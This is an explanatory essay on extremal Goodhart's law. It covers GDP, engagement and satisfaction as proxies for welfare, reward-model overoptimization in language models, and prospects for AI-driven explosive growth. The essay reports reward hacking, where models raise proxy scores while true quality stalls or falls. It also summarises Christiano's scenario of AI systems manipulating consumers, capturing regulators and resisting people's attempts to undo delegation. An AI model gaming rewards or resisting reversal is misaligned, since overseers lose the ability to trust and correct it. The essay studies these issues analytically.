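# Extremal Goodhart in the economy: when AI pushes GDP, engagement and satisfaction beyond the range where they tracked welfare

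## Proxies for welfare and how they fail

Governments and firms cannot directly observe how well people's lives are going, so they guide their decisions with measures such as national output, hours spent on a service and answers to satisfaction surveys. These measures tracked human welfare in past data. Extremal Goodhart is one way this relationship can fail. Strong optimization of a measure pushes an economy or a service into conditions unlike those in the past data, and the relationship may not hold there. Artificial intelligence strengthens this optimization and also changes the economies in which the measures tracked welfare.

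Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation by managing an intermediate quantity, and they settled on the money supply. Economists define the money supply in several ways, and each country tended to pick the definition that had so far had the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, later recalled the episode in an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He repeats a remark attributed to Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Goodhart thought some weakening was natural after an oil shock, a property boom and bust and a sharp rise in inflation, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for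 the very measure of money that each country had chosen to control.

Goodhart stated the observation in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper for a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia hosted in Sydney in July 1975. His law holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as an offhand remark, based on limited observation and no theory. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it a more familiar form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording explains why the collapse happens or how much pressure it takes.

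### Proxy, target, pressure and range

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of something harder to measure, called the target. (Central bankers used "target" for the money figure they announced, which here is the proxy.) For the measures below, the target is welfare, meaning how well people's lives go.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects or produces states that score high on the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who permits only states of a system in which the proxy reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the pressure. Incentives, evolution and AI training can also exert optimization pressure.

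The validated range of a proxy is the set of conditions in which people have observed it to track its target. The philosopher Sven Neth uses a related idea in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), where he calls a proxy "locally valid" if, near the starting point, raising the proxy also raises what we care about. Unlike the validated range, local validity does not depend on what anyone has observed. A proxy may keep working far outside its validated range, where nobody has yet been able to check it.

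### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, and illustrated all four with height and skill at basketball. Height is the proxy in every example except the causal one, where it is the target and basketball is the proxy.

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the gap between proxy and target. Height helps, but the best player of the day stood 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer would probably not play as well.
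- Causal: the proxy and the target go together, but forcing one up does nothing for the other. Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball.
- Extremal: states with an extreme proxy value differ from the ordinary states in which people observed the relationship. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Adversarial: optimizing a proxy gives other agents a reason to tie their own goals to it. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

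Wadlow's case shows how the extremal variant differs from the others. The measurement was accurate, nobody cheated, and the causal link was real, since height does help a basketball player. The proxy still failed because the pituitary disorder that made him so tall also had other effects. People like Wadlow are so rare that they barely affect the overall correlation between height and skill, so a strong correlation in ordinary data is weak evidence about extreme values.

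When regressional error is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, even though it will turn out somewhat worse than its score suggests. Under extremal failure, the highest-scoring option can be worse than one with a moderately high score. Causal failure arises only when someone intervenes to change the proxy rather than choosing among existing cases, and adversarial failure requires an adversary. Extremal failure requires neither, only enough optimization pressure to reach cases outside the range already observed.

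Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways extremal Goodhart can occur. In model insufficiency, a simplified relationship fits the observed range but omits terms that matter beyond it. In a change of regime, the process linking proxy and target changes past some point, as the relation between height above ground and wind speed does above the atmospheric boundary layer.

Real cases usually mix the variants. Garrabrant regards the adversarial one as the main mechanism behind the original law. Goodhart's own account supports him, because it describes people adjusting their behaviour to meet a control and authorities liking to show that they hit the targets they announced. The money targets are therefore a good example of a proxy failing under pressure, but only a partial example of extremal Goodhart. The shocks of 1973 and 1974 had also moved economies away from the conditions of the earlier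 data, and the historical record does not cleanly separate the effect of this shift from that of adversarial behaviour.

### Three measures that stand in for welfare

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a year. Real GDP adjusts that figure for price changes. GDP can be calculated by adding up consumption, private investment, public expenditure, exports minus imports, and changes in inventories. Finance ministries and central banks use it to judge how far an economy has fallen and how much stimulus it needs. *GDP*, an essay from the think tank Policy Research in Macroeconomics, gives an example. If each extra pound of public spending raises output by £2.50, close to John Maynard Keynes's estimate for the United States, a government facing a £100 billion fall in output would need to spend £40 billion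 to reverse it.

Managing the economy in this way was close to GDP's original purpose. In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette secured a resolution ordering a report on US national income, the forerunner of GDP. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), La Follette saw federal spending as a key to leaving the Depression and wanted the information to help decide how to allocate it. The economist Simon Kuznets led the work, and the Senate received the report in January 1934.

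The U.S. Senate report *National Income, 1929-32* contains the best-known warning about the measure, that "the welfare of a nation can, therefore, scarcely be inferred" from national income as Kuznets had defined it. He pointed out that national income covers mainly work whose results reach the market, so it leaves out the housework of some 30 million families. It values services at market prices, which depend on how income is distributed, so the same personal services fetch more in a country with a rich upper class. Income figures also don't record how intense and unpleasant the work is, which Kuznets called the reverse side of income. He objected in particular to the inference that a 30 percent fall in real national income means a 30 percent fall in welfare.

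A page earlier, though, Kuznets had written that income per head, once adjusted for changes in the value of money, is "illuminating of movements in the nation's economic welfare". The two statements are compatible because he thought the number was useful but would mislead readers who didn't keep its definition in mind.

Kuznets came close to describing the extremal problem when he noted that leaving out housework distorted the figures more during the Depression than it otherwise would have, because families did more for themselves as the market economy shrank. Omitting odd jobs also somewhat exaggerated the fall in income from 1929 to 1932. An omission that stays roughly constant does little harm to comparisons over time, but it begins to matter when conditions change enough to move activity into or out of what the statistics cover.

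Later evidence supports GDP fairly well as a proxy for welfare. *Growth and well-being*, published by Microeconomic Insights, summarizes research that built a broader statistic from consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality and found it highly correlated with GDP per head across countries. But the two measures often differed widely for individual countries. On the broader one, Western Europe was considerably closer to the United States than GDP suggests, and many developing countries were further behind. Mortality was the largest source of these differences. GDP therefore ranks countries well overall but can mislead badly about a particular one, roughly as one would expect of a sound but incomplete proxy within its validated range.

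Goodhart himself has since joined the critics. Goodhart and Goodhart (2024), in *GDP has lost its usefulness as a measure of real growth*, give the example of a middle-aged person who stops working full-time to look after an elderly relative at home. GDP falls by part of the carer's output and the fees of a private care home, yet in most cases the relative is much happier, so welfare may rise as GDP falls. Economists now disagree more about what to add to GDP than about whether to supplement it, and some have pressed the United Nations on that choice, as the Bennett School's *Beyond GDP* (2026) reports.

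Engagement is measured use of a service, such as time spent, clicks and return visits. Firms that run social networks, video sites and chatbots can use it to decide what to show and which version of a product to keep. The case for engagement as a proxy for welfare rests on revealed preference, which means inferring what makes people better off from what they choose. If people keep coming back to something when they are free to leave, they probably get something from it. This is a reasonable default, and markets for ordinary goods depend on similar reasoning. But engagement has less direct support than GDP, because people's choices are both the measure and the evidence that it tracks welfare.

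Reported satisfaction is what people say when asked how their life is going, or how good a product or a reply was. Governments collect the first kind of answer in surveys, and Bhutan has written gross national happiness into its constitution. Firms collect the second kind as ratings. Satisfaction has an advantage over GDP and engagement because it comes from the person concerned, and so can reflect things that have no price and leave no trace in behaviour. Answers about life as a whole also tend to track people's circumstances; unemployed people and people in poor health report lower satisfaction. But anyone who wants a higher score can get it either by improving people's lives or by influencing how they answer.

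### What AI changes

AI adds optimization pressure to these measures. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that Goodhart effects matter more when more power goes into optimizing the proxy, which makes them especially serious for AI. Neth gives two related reasons. Developers often train AI systems under heavy optimization pressure, which will probably grow if they keep adding computing power. Deployment on a planetary scale then multiplies the harm from any proxy that fails, whereas a manager with a bad sales metric damages one department.

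AI also changes the conditions under which these proxies tracked welfare. The evidence for GDP comes from economies in which most output required human workers, who then spent their wages on it. People came to trust ratings and surveys when nobody could easily study and persuade respondents one at a time. If AI alters those conditions, a proxy can leave its validated range even when nobody is targeting it, much as the Depression moved work out of the market and into the home. Targeting a measure and changing the conditions around it can also reinforce each other, since competition for output and profit drives much of the spread of AI.

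None of this implies that using proxies to guide decisions is a mistake today, because Neth stresses that his results concern the long run and that optimizing a proxy can improve matters in the short run. His results do not establish when the improvement ends, so a decade of good outcomes from optimizing a measure could be followed by further improvement or by decline.

### Christiano's society-wide version

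In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied Goodhart's law to a whole society, whereas most discussion of the law concerns one institution and one metric. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, but trial and error can't settle how to help Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and between improving someone's reported life satisfaction and helping that person live a good life. Existing institutions already favour the measurable goals. He argues that machine learning widens the gap because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for improving whatever has a score.

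In his story, companies deliver value to consumers, as measured by profit, and people get richer for a while. Eventually profit comes mostly from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and police forces raise the reported sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. People notice some of this and repair the proxies. As the system grows more complex, the repairs also become too hard for human reasoning, so people hand them to the same trial and error, with its own easily measured objective. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. A state that slows this process falls behind economically and militarily, and the system optimizes for appearing prosperous, among other goals.

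Christiano later gave another reason why reversal would be hard. On the interview podcast AXRP (2021), he said that once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way to get it done, and the system they have built could stop them from undoing the delegation.

Christiano does not use Garrabrant's vocabulary, and much of what he describes is manipulation, which belongs with the adversarial variant. His account also has an extremal element, because profit is a fair guide to consumer benefit as long as serving customers is the easiest way to earn it, but a much stronger search may find easier ways without anyone intending the change. The essay's second part concerns a different danger, AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

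*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the first part of Christiano's scenario as easy-to-measure goals being "optimized well past the point when they correlated with what we actually want". It offers three reasons to doubt that this is likely enough to be worth worrying about, without calling any of them decisive. The likelihood depends largely on whether AI helps more with measurable goals than with others. If one AI system helped Bob think through his vote as effectively as another helped a campaign win it, the gap between the two kinds of goal would stay as it is today. Christiano expects the campaign to benefit first, because it can count votes, while nobody has a comparable measure of how well Bob has reasoned.

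## How strong optimization breaks a good proxy

The two small examples below use invented numbers to illustrate Manheim and Garrabrant's two routes to extremal failure, model insufficiency and a change of regime. In both, the data are accurate and the proxy works well within its validated range, but strong optimization still does harm.

### A missing term

Suppose welfare W depends on some quantity x, such as output, according to the formula W = x − 0.05x². Analysts don't know the formula and have data only for x between 0 and 2. They fit a straight line to the data, roughly W = 0.9x + 0.03. The line accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in welfare over that range and is never off by more than about 0.03. On this evidence, a government adopts x as its proxy for welfare and pushes it up.

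| x | Welfare according to the line | Actual welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 5 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 30 | 27.0 | −15 |

Welfare peaks at x = 10, returns to zero at 20 and falls to −15 at 30. The same formula holds throughout, but its squared term subtracts only 0.2 at x = 2, compared with 5 at x = 10 and 45 at x = 30. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this problem in machine learning, where a modeller assumes a simple polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. Selection then moves the system to where those terms matter. They write that the problem more often arises because people approximate a complex system from observations made before anyone optimized it.

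The data do contain a faint warning, since welfare rises by 1 per unit of x at the bottom of the range and by 0.8 at the top. Perfect readings would reveal this bend, but if each welfare reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, analysts need about 700 readings before the estimated bend is two standard errors from zero. American national accounts begin in 1929 and supply fewer than a hundred annual readings.

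### A changed relationship

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of a change of regime, the goal G equals the metric M plus one term up to a threshold a, and M plus a different term beyond it:

- G = M + p where M ≤ a
- G = M + q where M > a

If p and q are fixed numbers and q is smaller, the goal drops once, by p − q, when the metric crosses the threshold. Beyond the threshold, the goal again rises one for one with the metric, so raising the metric far enough makes up the loss.

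A reversal of the slope does more damage. Let G = M up to a threshold of M = 10, and G = 20 − M above it. The goal peaks at the threshold, falls to zero at M = 20 and reaches −10 at M = 30, much as in the first example. Here, though, even perfect readings at every point up to the threshold would show no bend, because they would all lie exactly on the line G = M.

The change can also happen in the instrument. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance. The relation between measured wind speed and damage then changes, even if a given real wind speed still causes the same damage.

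### Why more data from the same range cannot settle it

Observations below 10 can't reveal a change of regime at 10, because a world with that threshold and a world without it produce identical observations below it. A finite set of observations can't rule out a missing term either. For any such set, we can add to the fitted formula a term that equals zero at every observed value of x, such as the product of the differences between x and each observed value, multiplied by any constant. The new formula fits the observations exactly as well as the old one, and a suitable constant gives it any value we choose at x = 30. Further observations will eventually expose a simple bend like the one above, but more complicated formulas will always still fit the data.

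Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the same point about trained models in *Take Goodhart Seriously*: far more predictors fit a finite sample than match the truth beyond it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes the point for AI agents. In most training situations, the true goal and a proxy goal call for the same behaviour, while deployment contains many more situations in which they call for different behaviour. If such situations are rare enough in training, a high training score is weak evidence about which goal the agent has learned.

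If a proxy never differs from its target by more than some amount ε in any possible state, maximizing it loses at most 2ε of the target, however strong the optimization. At worst, the proxy undervalues the best state by ε and overvalues the chosen state by ε. Data from the validated range can support such a bound only inside that range, so extending it requires other information. Maier and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance is right for someone who has only the data, but someone who knows the mechanism can do better. For example, the maker of a wind gauge knows its tolerance before it is exposed to a storm.

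### What the proxy leaves out

Welfare depends on many things, and a practical proxy covers only some of them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an abstract example of why this matters more as optimization gets stronger. A proxy and a target are positively correlated and follow a bell-shaped distribution that is cut off at a fixed distance from the centre. Someone draws many points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. With a modest number of draws, that point usually scores well on the target too. With a vast number, it lies near the boundary point where the proxy is at its maximum and the target is only average, because the outcome now depends on the limits of what is possible rather than on the correlation.

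*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, the world has attributes that people care about. Increasing any attribute raises welfare but leaves less room for the others under a shared limit on what is feasible. An optimizer keeps raising a proxy that counts some of the attributes and omits at least one.

Their first theorem holds that if this process ever settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not yet have settled.

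The result may be tolerable, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is ruinous, meaning that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes welfare below whatever level one cares to name:

- For every level of welfare, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because each further unit of an attribute then adds less welfare for the resources it takes.
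- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage before it reaches its minimum.

The model's example is a system that recommends content. Welfare is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. When the system optimizes this proxy in simulation, welfare rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the proxy consists of any other two attributes.

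Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Welfare, the sum of all four, is then 16. Shifting resources towards the proxy can bring all four to 5, where welfare reaches its maximum of 20. If the shift continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement quality rise to about 7.1 each, but welfare falls to 14.1, below where it began. The proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement quality, rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

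In this example, the loss stops at 14.1 because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. When the second condition fails in this way, optimization still pushes the omitted attributes down to their floor, but the floor limits the damage. A pollution limit or a minimum wage can set such a floor by law. The first condition fails if, for example, welfare is the sum of two attributes and the resource limit applies to that same sum. Even moving everything from one attribute to the other then leaves welfare unchanged. When the first condition fails, harm is no longer guaranteed, but a particular proxy may still cause it.

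The model also assumes that omitted attributes always compete with counted ones for resources. If a counted attribute depends on an omitted one, as output may depend on workers' health, optimizing the counted attribute favors preserving the omitted one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that welfare can keep rising if the optimizer holds the omitted attributes fixed, or if people revise the proxy often enough while the world changes slowly.

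Wang and Huang later proved an equilibrium version of this result, according to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026). In their version, an agent that optimizes a limited evaluation signal must under-invest in the qualities the signal omits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe takes skill. A sufficiently capable agent causes one unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting capability to the right level avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, so results improve and then worsen as capability grows.

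### Failure by noise

Strongly optimizing a proxy can also give disappointing results when the proxy's relationship with the goal is the same everywhere. Let the proxy be M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error. Selecting for high M favours large errors as well as large values of G, as in the regressional variant. How much this matters depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

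In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied how stricter selection on a proxy affects the goal, first assuming that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, the expected goal keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, although the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates slowly fades. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, stricter selection helps up to a point and then makes no difference. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, meaning that further optimization is useless but harmless.

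The result changes when the error has a heavier tail, as in a power-law distribution, where enormous values are rare but far more common than in a normal one. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the expected goal value first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to the average for unselected candidates. At the extreme, nearly all of a candidate's score is error, so the score is almost useless for judging its goal value. The correlation between score and goal can even turn negative within the selected group, because a candidate with a low goal value needs a larger error to qualify, and power-law errors that clear a higher bar tend to clear it by more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier, and a proxy whose error has the thinner tail remains excellent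 under any amount of selection.

How strictly one can select on a proxy depends heavily on how its errors are distributed, even when its correlation with the goal is fixed. At a correlation of 0.99, their rule of thumb for power-law errors and a bounded goal is to select no more strictly than the top 14 percent. Their formula for normal errors would allow selection down to roughly one candidate in fifty billion.

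*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent and adds a benign case, in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero while the goal still rises to its maximum. This happens when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. If the two are uncorrelated and the goal has four times the variance of the error, each extra unit of proxy raises the expected goal by about 0.8 units, however high the proxy goes. A loss of correlation among top candidates therefore does not prove that optimization has stopped working.

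Dependence between the error and the goal can also make matters much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. Stricter selection then lowers the expected goal without limit. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large errors occur with low values of the goal, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. This happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a light tail gives no protection in such cases.

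Repeating a measurement helps to distinguish noise from extremal failure. If random error produced a candidate's high score, a second reading with an independent error will usually be lower. In an extremal failure, the second reading would probably be about as high as the first, because the score is accurate but no longer indicates a good outcome. For example, a second measurement would have confirmed Robert Wadlow's extreme height, but he needed leg braces to walk.

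### Whether extrapolation error deserves the name

Manheim and Garrabrant note that statisticians call a form of extremal failure out-of-sample prediction. An ordinary extrapolation error may not count as Goodhart's law, though, because Goodhart wrote about pressure applied for control, and a forecast can fail outside its range when nobody is trying to control anything.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* makes a related objection to the regressional variant. If taller players are better on average at every height, height is as good a measure of ability among the very tall as it was before, so no statistical regularity has collapsed. The post suggests reserving Goodhart's name for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation, which would still include extremal failure. David Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already made some of these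 distinctions more clearly, and the paper does define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal to collapse.

By that definition, when a proxy stops working because a war or an invention transformed the economy, the failure is only an extrapolation error. It is extremal Goodhart if firms or governments pushed the economy outside the range where the proxy tracked welfare by pursuing the proxy itself. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, because optimizing the proxy less strongly helps only if the optimization caused the failure.

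### Measurements in language models

AI researchers can repeat a language model's training at different strengths of optimization, which nobody can do with an economy. Developers commonly train a reward model, a proxy for human judgement, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then tune the language model to score well on it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the tuning gets stronger. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model compared pairs of answers, and they used its choices to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores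 highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself, step by step, towards higher-scoring answers.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* gives a simple case: for someone who keeps sampling until an answer falls in some chosen set, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the chance that a single answer falls in it. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance thus corresponds to about 6.9 units. With d for the square root of the divergence, and α and β for fitted constants, the "gold" score from the large model followed these curves:

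- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The first curve has the same form as the worked example and matches it exactly when α = 1 and β = 0.05. In both curves the gold score rises, peaks and falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for n up to 60,000. The predictions held because the researchers could measure the gold score and the curve had already begun to bend in their initial data. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

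They expected extremal Goodhart to account for most of the β term, as answers moved away from those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because that held in its training data, and keep rewarding length long after it had stopped helping. They linked regressional error to the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α. They argued that well-behaved noise alone would let the gold score rise steadily with the proxy score, whereas it fell in the experiments. They acknowledged that noise that is not well behaved could also explain the fall, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law errors do produce a rise and a fall. The curves therefore establish overoptimization, but attributing most of β to extremal Goodhart is an interpretation.

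*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) keeps the general picture but revises parts of it, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In its account, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The divergence explains the initial rise, and the number of comparisons sets a ceiling. Taken literally, doubling the ceiling means raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth, since the plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

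In the theory's example showing that the ceiling can be reached, the proxy is the best estimate the comparisons allow, and the expected gain levels off instead of falling. The gain falls only if the proxy gives confident but wrong estimates for unfamiliar answers.

A proxy can also be poor from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model over about 15,000 reward calculations. The proxy reward, which was based on surface features of the answers, rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Optimization didn't help, though it did no clear harm, and because the true reward never rose, the run doesn't show a proxy being pushed beyond a range where it had been useful. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a more usual pattern, in which a high proxy reward accompanies real quality early in training but superficial features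 dominate the score later. Still, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, Goodhart's law "is not a theorem about every reward model".

Gao's and Aouad's teams both used a model in place of human judges, so their curves leave out any gap between what people choose and what is good for them. Gao's team also thought the models it optimized were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

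### What carries over to economies

The fitted constants do not carry over to an economy, which has no gold score to compare with GDP and no agreed equivalent of KL divergence for measuring its distance from past conditions. An economy also has only one history, whereas Gao and colleagues could draw a curve by repeating their experiment at different optimization strengths.

The results on selection apply most directly to firms. A company that tests thousands of versions of a product and keeps the one with the most engagement is doing something close to best-of-n sampling, whereas a government changes one economy gradually. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple case with 100,000 candidate recommendation algorithms, in which the measure underestimated how far past content would shape users' stated preferences. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm that ranked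 first on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best algorithm scored 56,539. They present the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence about real platforms.

The omitted-attribute theorem applies only in part to economies, because it assumes a fixed limit on what is feasible. Economic growth raises that limit, so health and leisure can improve while output rises, which fits the broad correlation between GDP and wider measures of welfare. The theorem applies more strongly where the shared resource can't grow. A day has 24 hours, so time people spend on a service is time they can't spend on sleep or friends. The theorem also assumes a single optimizer that never stops and a proxy that never changes. Competition for profit can act somewhat like that optimizer, but voters, courts and customers object to harms they can see, and governments revise their measures.

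The relationship between an economic proxy and welfare can shift while people are still collecting the data to check it. This problem was largely absent from the language-model experiments, because Gao and colleagues kept the gold model fixed while they optimized against its proxies. A recommendation system, however, changes the habits of the people who use it, and Maier and colleagues expect such feedback to intensify as AI systems gain more influence over their surroundings.

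## How far AI has moved economies outside their historical range, and how to tell

By late 2026, AI had not pushed American economic growth outside its historical range, although workers' share of output had fallen to its lowest recorded level. Growth could still leave that range if machines become able to build and run more machines with little human help. Statisticians have several ways to detect such a change in growth, but they cannot use most of them to determine whether GDP still tracks welfare.

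### Growth rates so far

Income per person in the United States has grown about 2 percent a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of work by the economist Charles Jones. Electric light, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during that time without changing the long-run rate.

Countries that are behind the technological frontier can copy what others have invented, and some have grown much faster. In their 2023 debate, *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu mention double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put peak growth in twentieth-century East Asia at around 12 percent a year.

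| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Catch-up growth adds less than its speed suggests to the range of incomes over which GDP has been checked against welfare. A poor country growing at 10 percent a year passes through income levels that richer countries reached earlier, and those countries have records of how people lived at each level. If the United States grew at that rate, its income would double about every seven years and reach levels nobody has observed.

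Explosive growth usually means growth of 30 percent a year or more. Clancy and Besiroglu use a lower threshold of ten times the past century's average rate, sustained for at least a decade. Ten years at 20 percent would produce as much growth as about 90 ordinary years.

### Machines that build machines

In standard models, output depends on capital (machines and buildings), labour and ideas. If an economy doubles its capital but not its workforce, output much less than doubles, because there are too few people to run the extra machines. In a common version of the model, where capital earns a third of income, output rises by only 26 percent. Investment alone therefore cannot sustain fast growth.

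Ideas are different because any number of people can use the same one at once, a point Besiroglu takes from the economist Paul Romer. Doubling capital and labour would double output even without new ideas, and because the extra workers also produce new ideas, output more than doubles. On one reading of unreliable data, larger populations produced more ideas for much of history, and the extra output supported still larger populations. But human populations cannot grow by more than a few percent a year, however rich they become.

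*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this limit would disappear if human-level AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled labour. The economy could then produce workers as it produces other goods, and growth could accelerate in four steps:

1. Machines produce output without human workers, so twice as many machines produce twice as much.
2. Their owners spend part of the output on more machines, which also produce output.
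3. With fixed technology, the economy grows at a constant rate that depends on how much each machine produces, how much of the output owners reinvest and how fast machines wear out.
4. Machines also do research, which raises the output of each machine and so increases the growth rate itself.

Suppose machines worth 100 produce 40 a year, their owners reinvest half of that, and machines worth 5 wear out each year. The stock of machines and its output then grow by 15 percent a year. If research doubles the output of each machine, growth rises to 35 percent.

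AI research could accelerate before the rest of the economy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this possibility with a number r, which exceeds 1 when growth in automated research labour outpaces the rising difficulty of finding improvements. It reports central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three subfields. If AI systems took over all AI research, r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. According to the paper, automation had not yet reached the point where this process starts, though it was probably getting close. Faster AI progress would not raise GDP at the same rate, since most production involves more than software.

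### Why bottlenecks could slow growth

The main objection is that production needs many different tasks, and doing more of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate total output Y from the output of each task, Yᵢ:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. They assume σ is well below 1, which makes every task essential. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both tasks have an output of 2, total output is 1. Raising the first task's output to 200 brings the total to only 1.98, and no further increase can bring it above 2.

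The gain is smaller still when substitution is harder. At σ = 0.2, unlimited output of one of the two tasks raises the total by 19 percent. Conversable Economist reports that one of Jones's illustrative calculations also gives a 19 percent gain in GDP if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of economic inputs. Jones also notes that an ordinary desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth stayed near 2 percent.

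Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their later growth in total factor productivity, the output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The estimate relies on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research about which tasks machines took over and when, a measurement they call heroic.

Jones and Tonetti's model projects growth of only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, the model produces infinite income around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last human tasks. Their fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come sooner, and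 so expects growth of at least 30 percent by then.

Physical work may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a bottleneck as a task that prevents output from growing without limit unless the amount of the task done, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of computing power, the economy will still need human labour.

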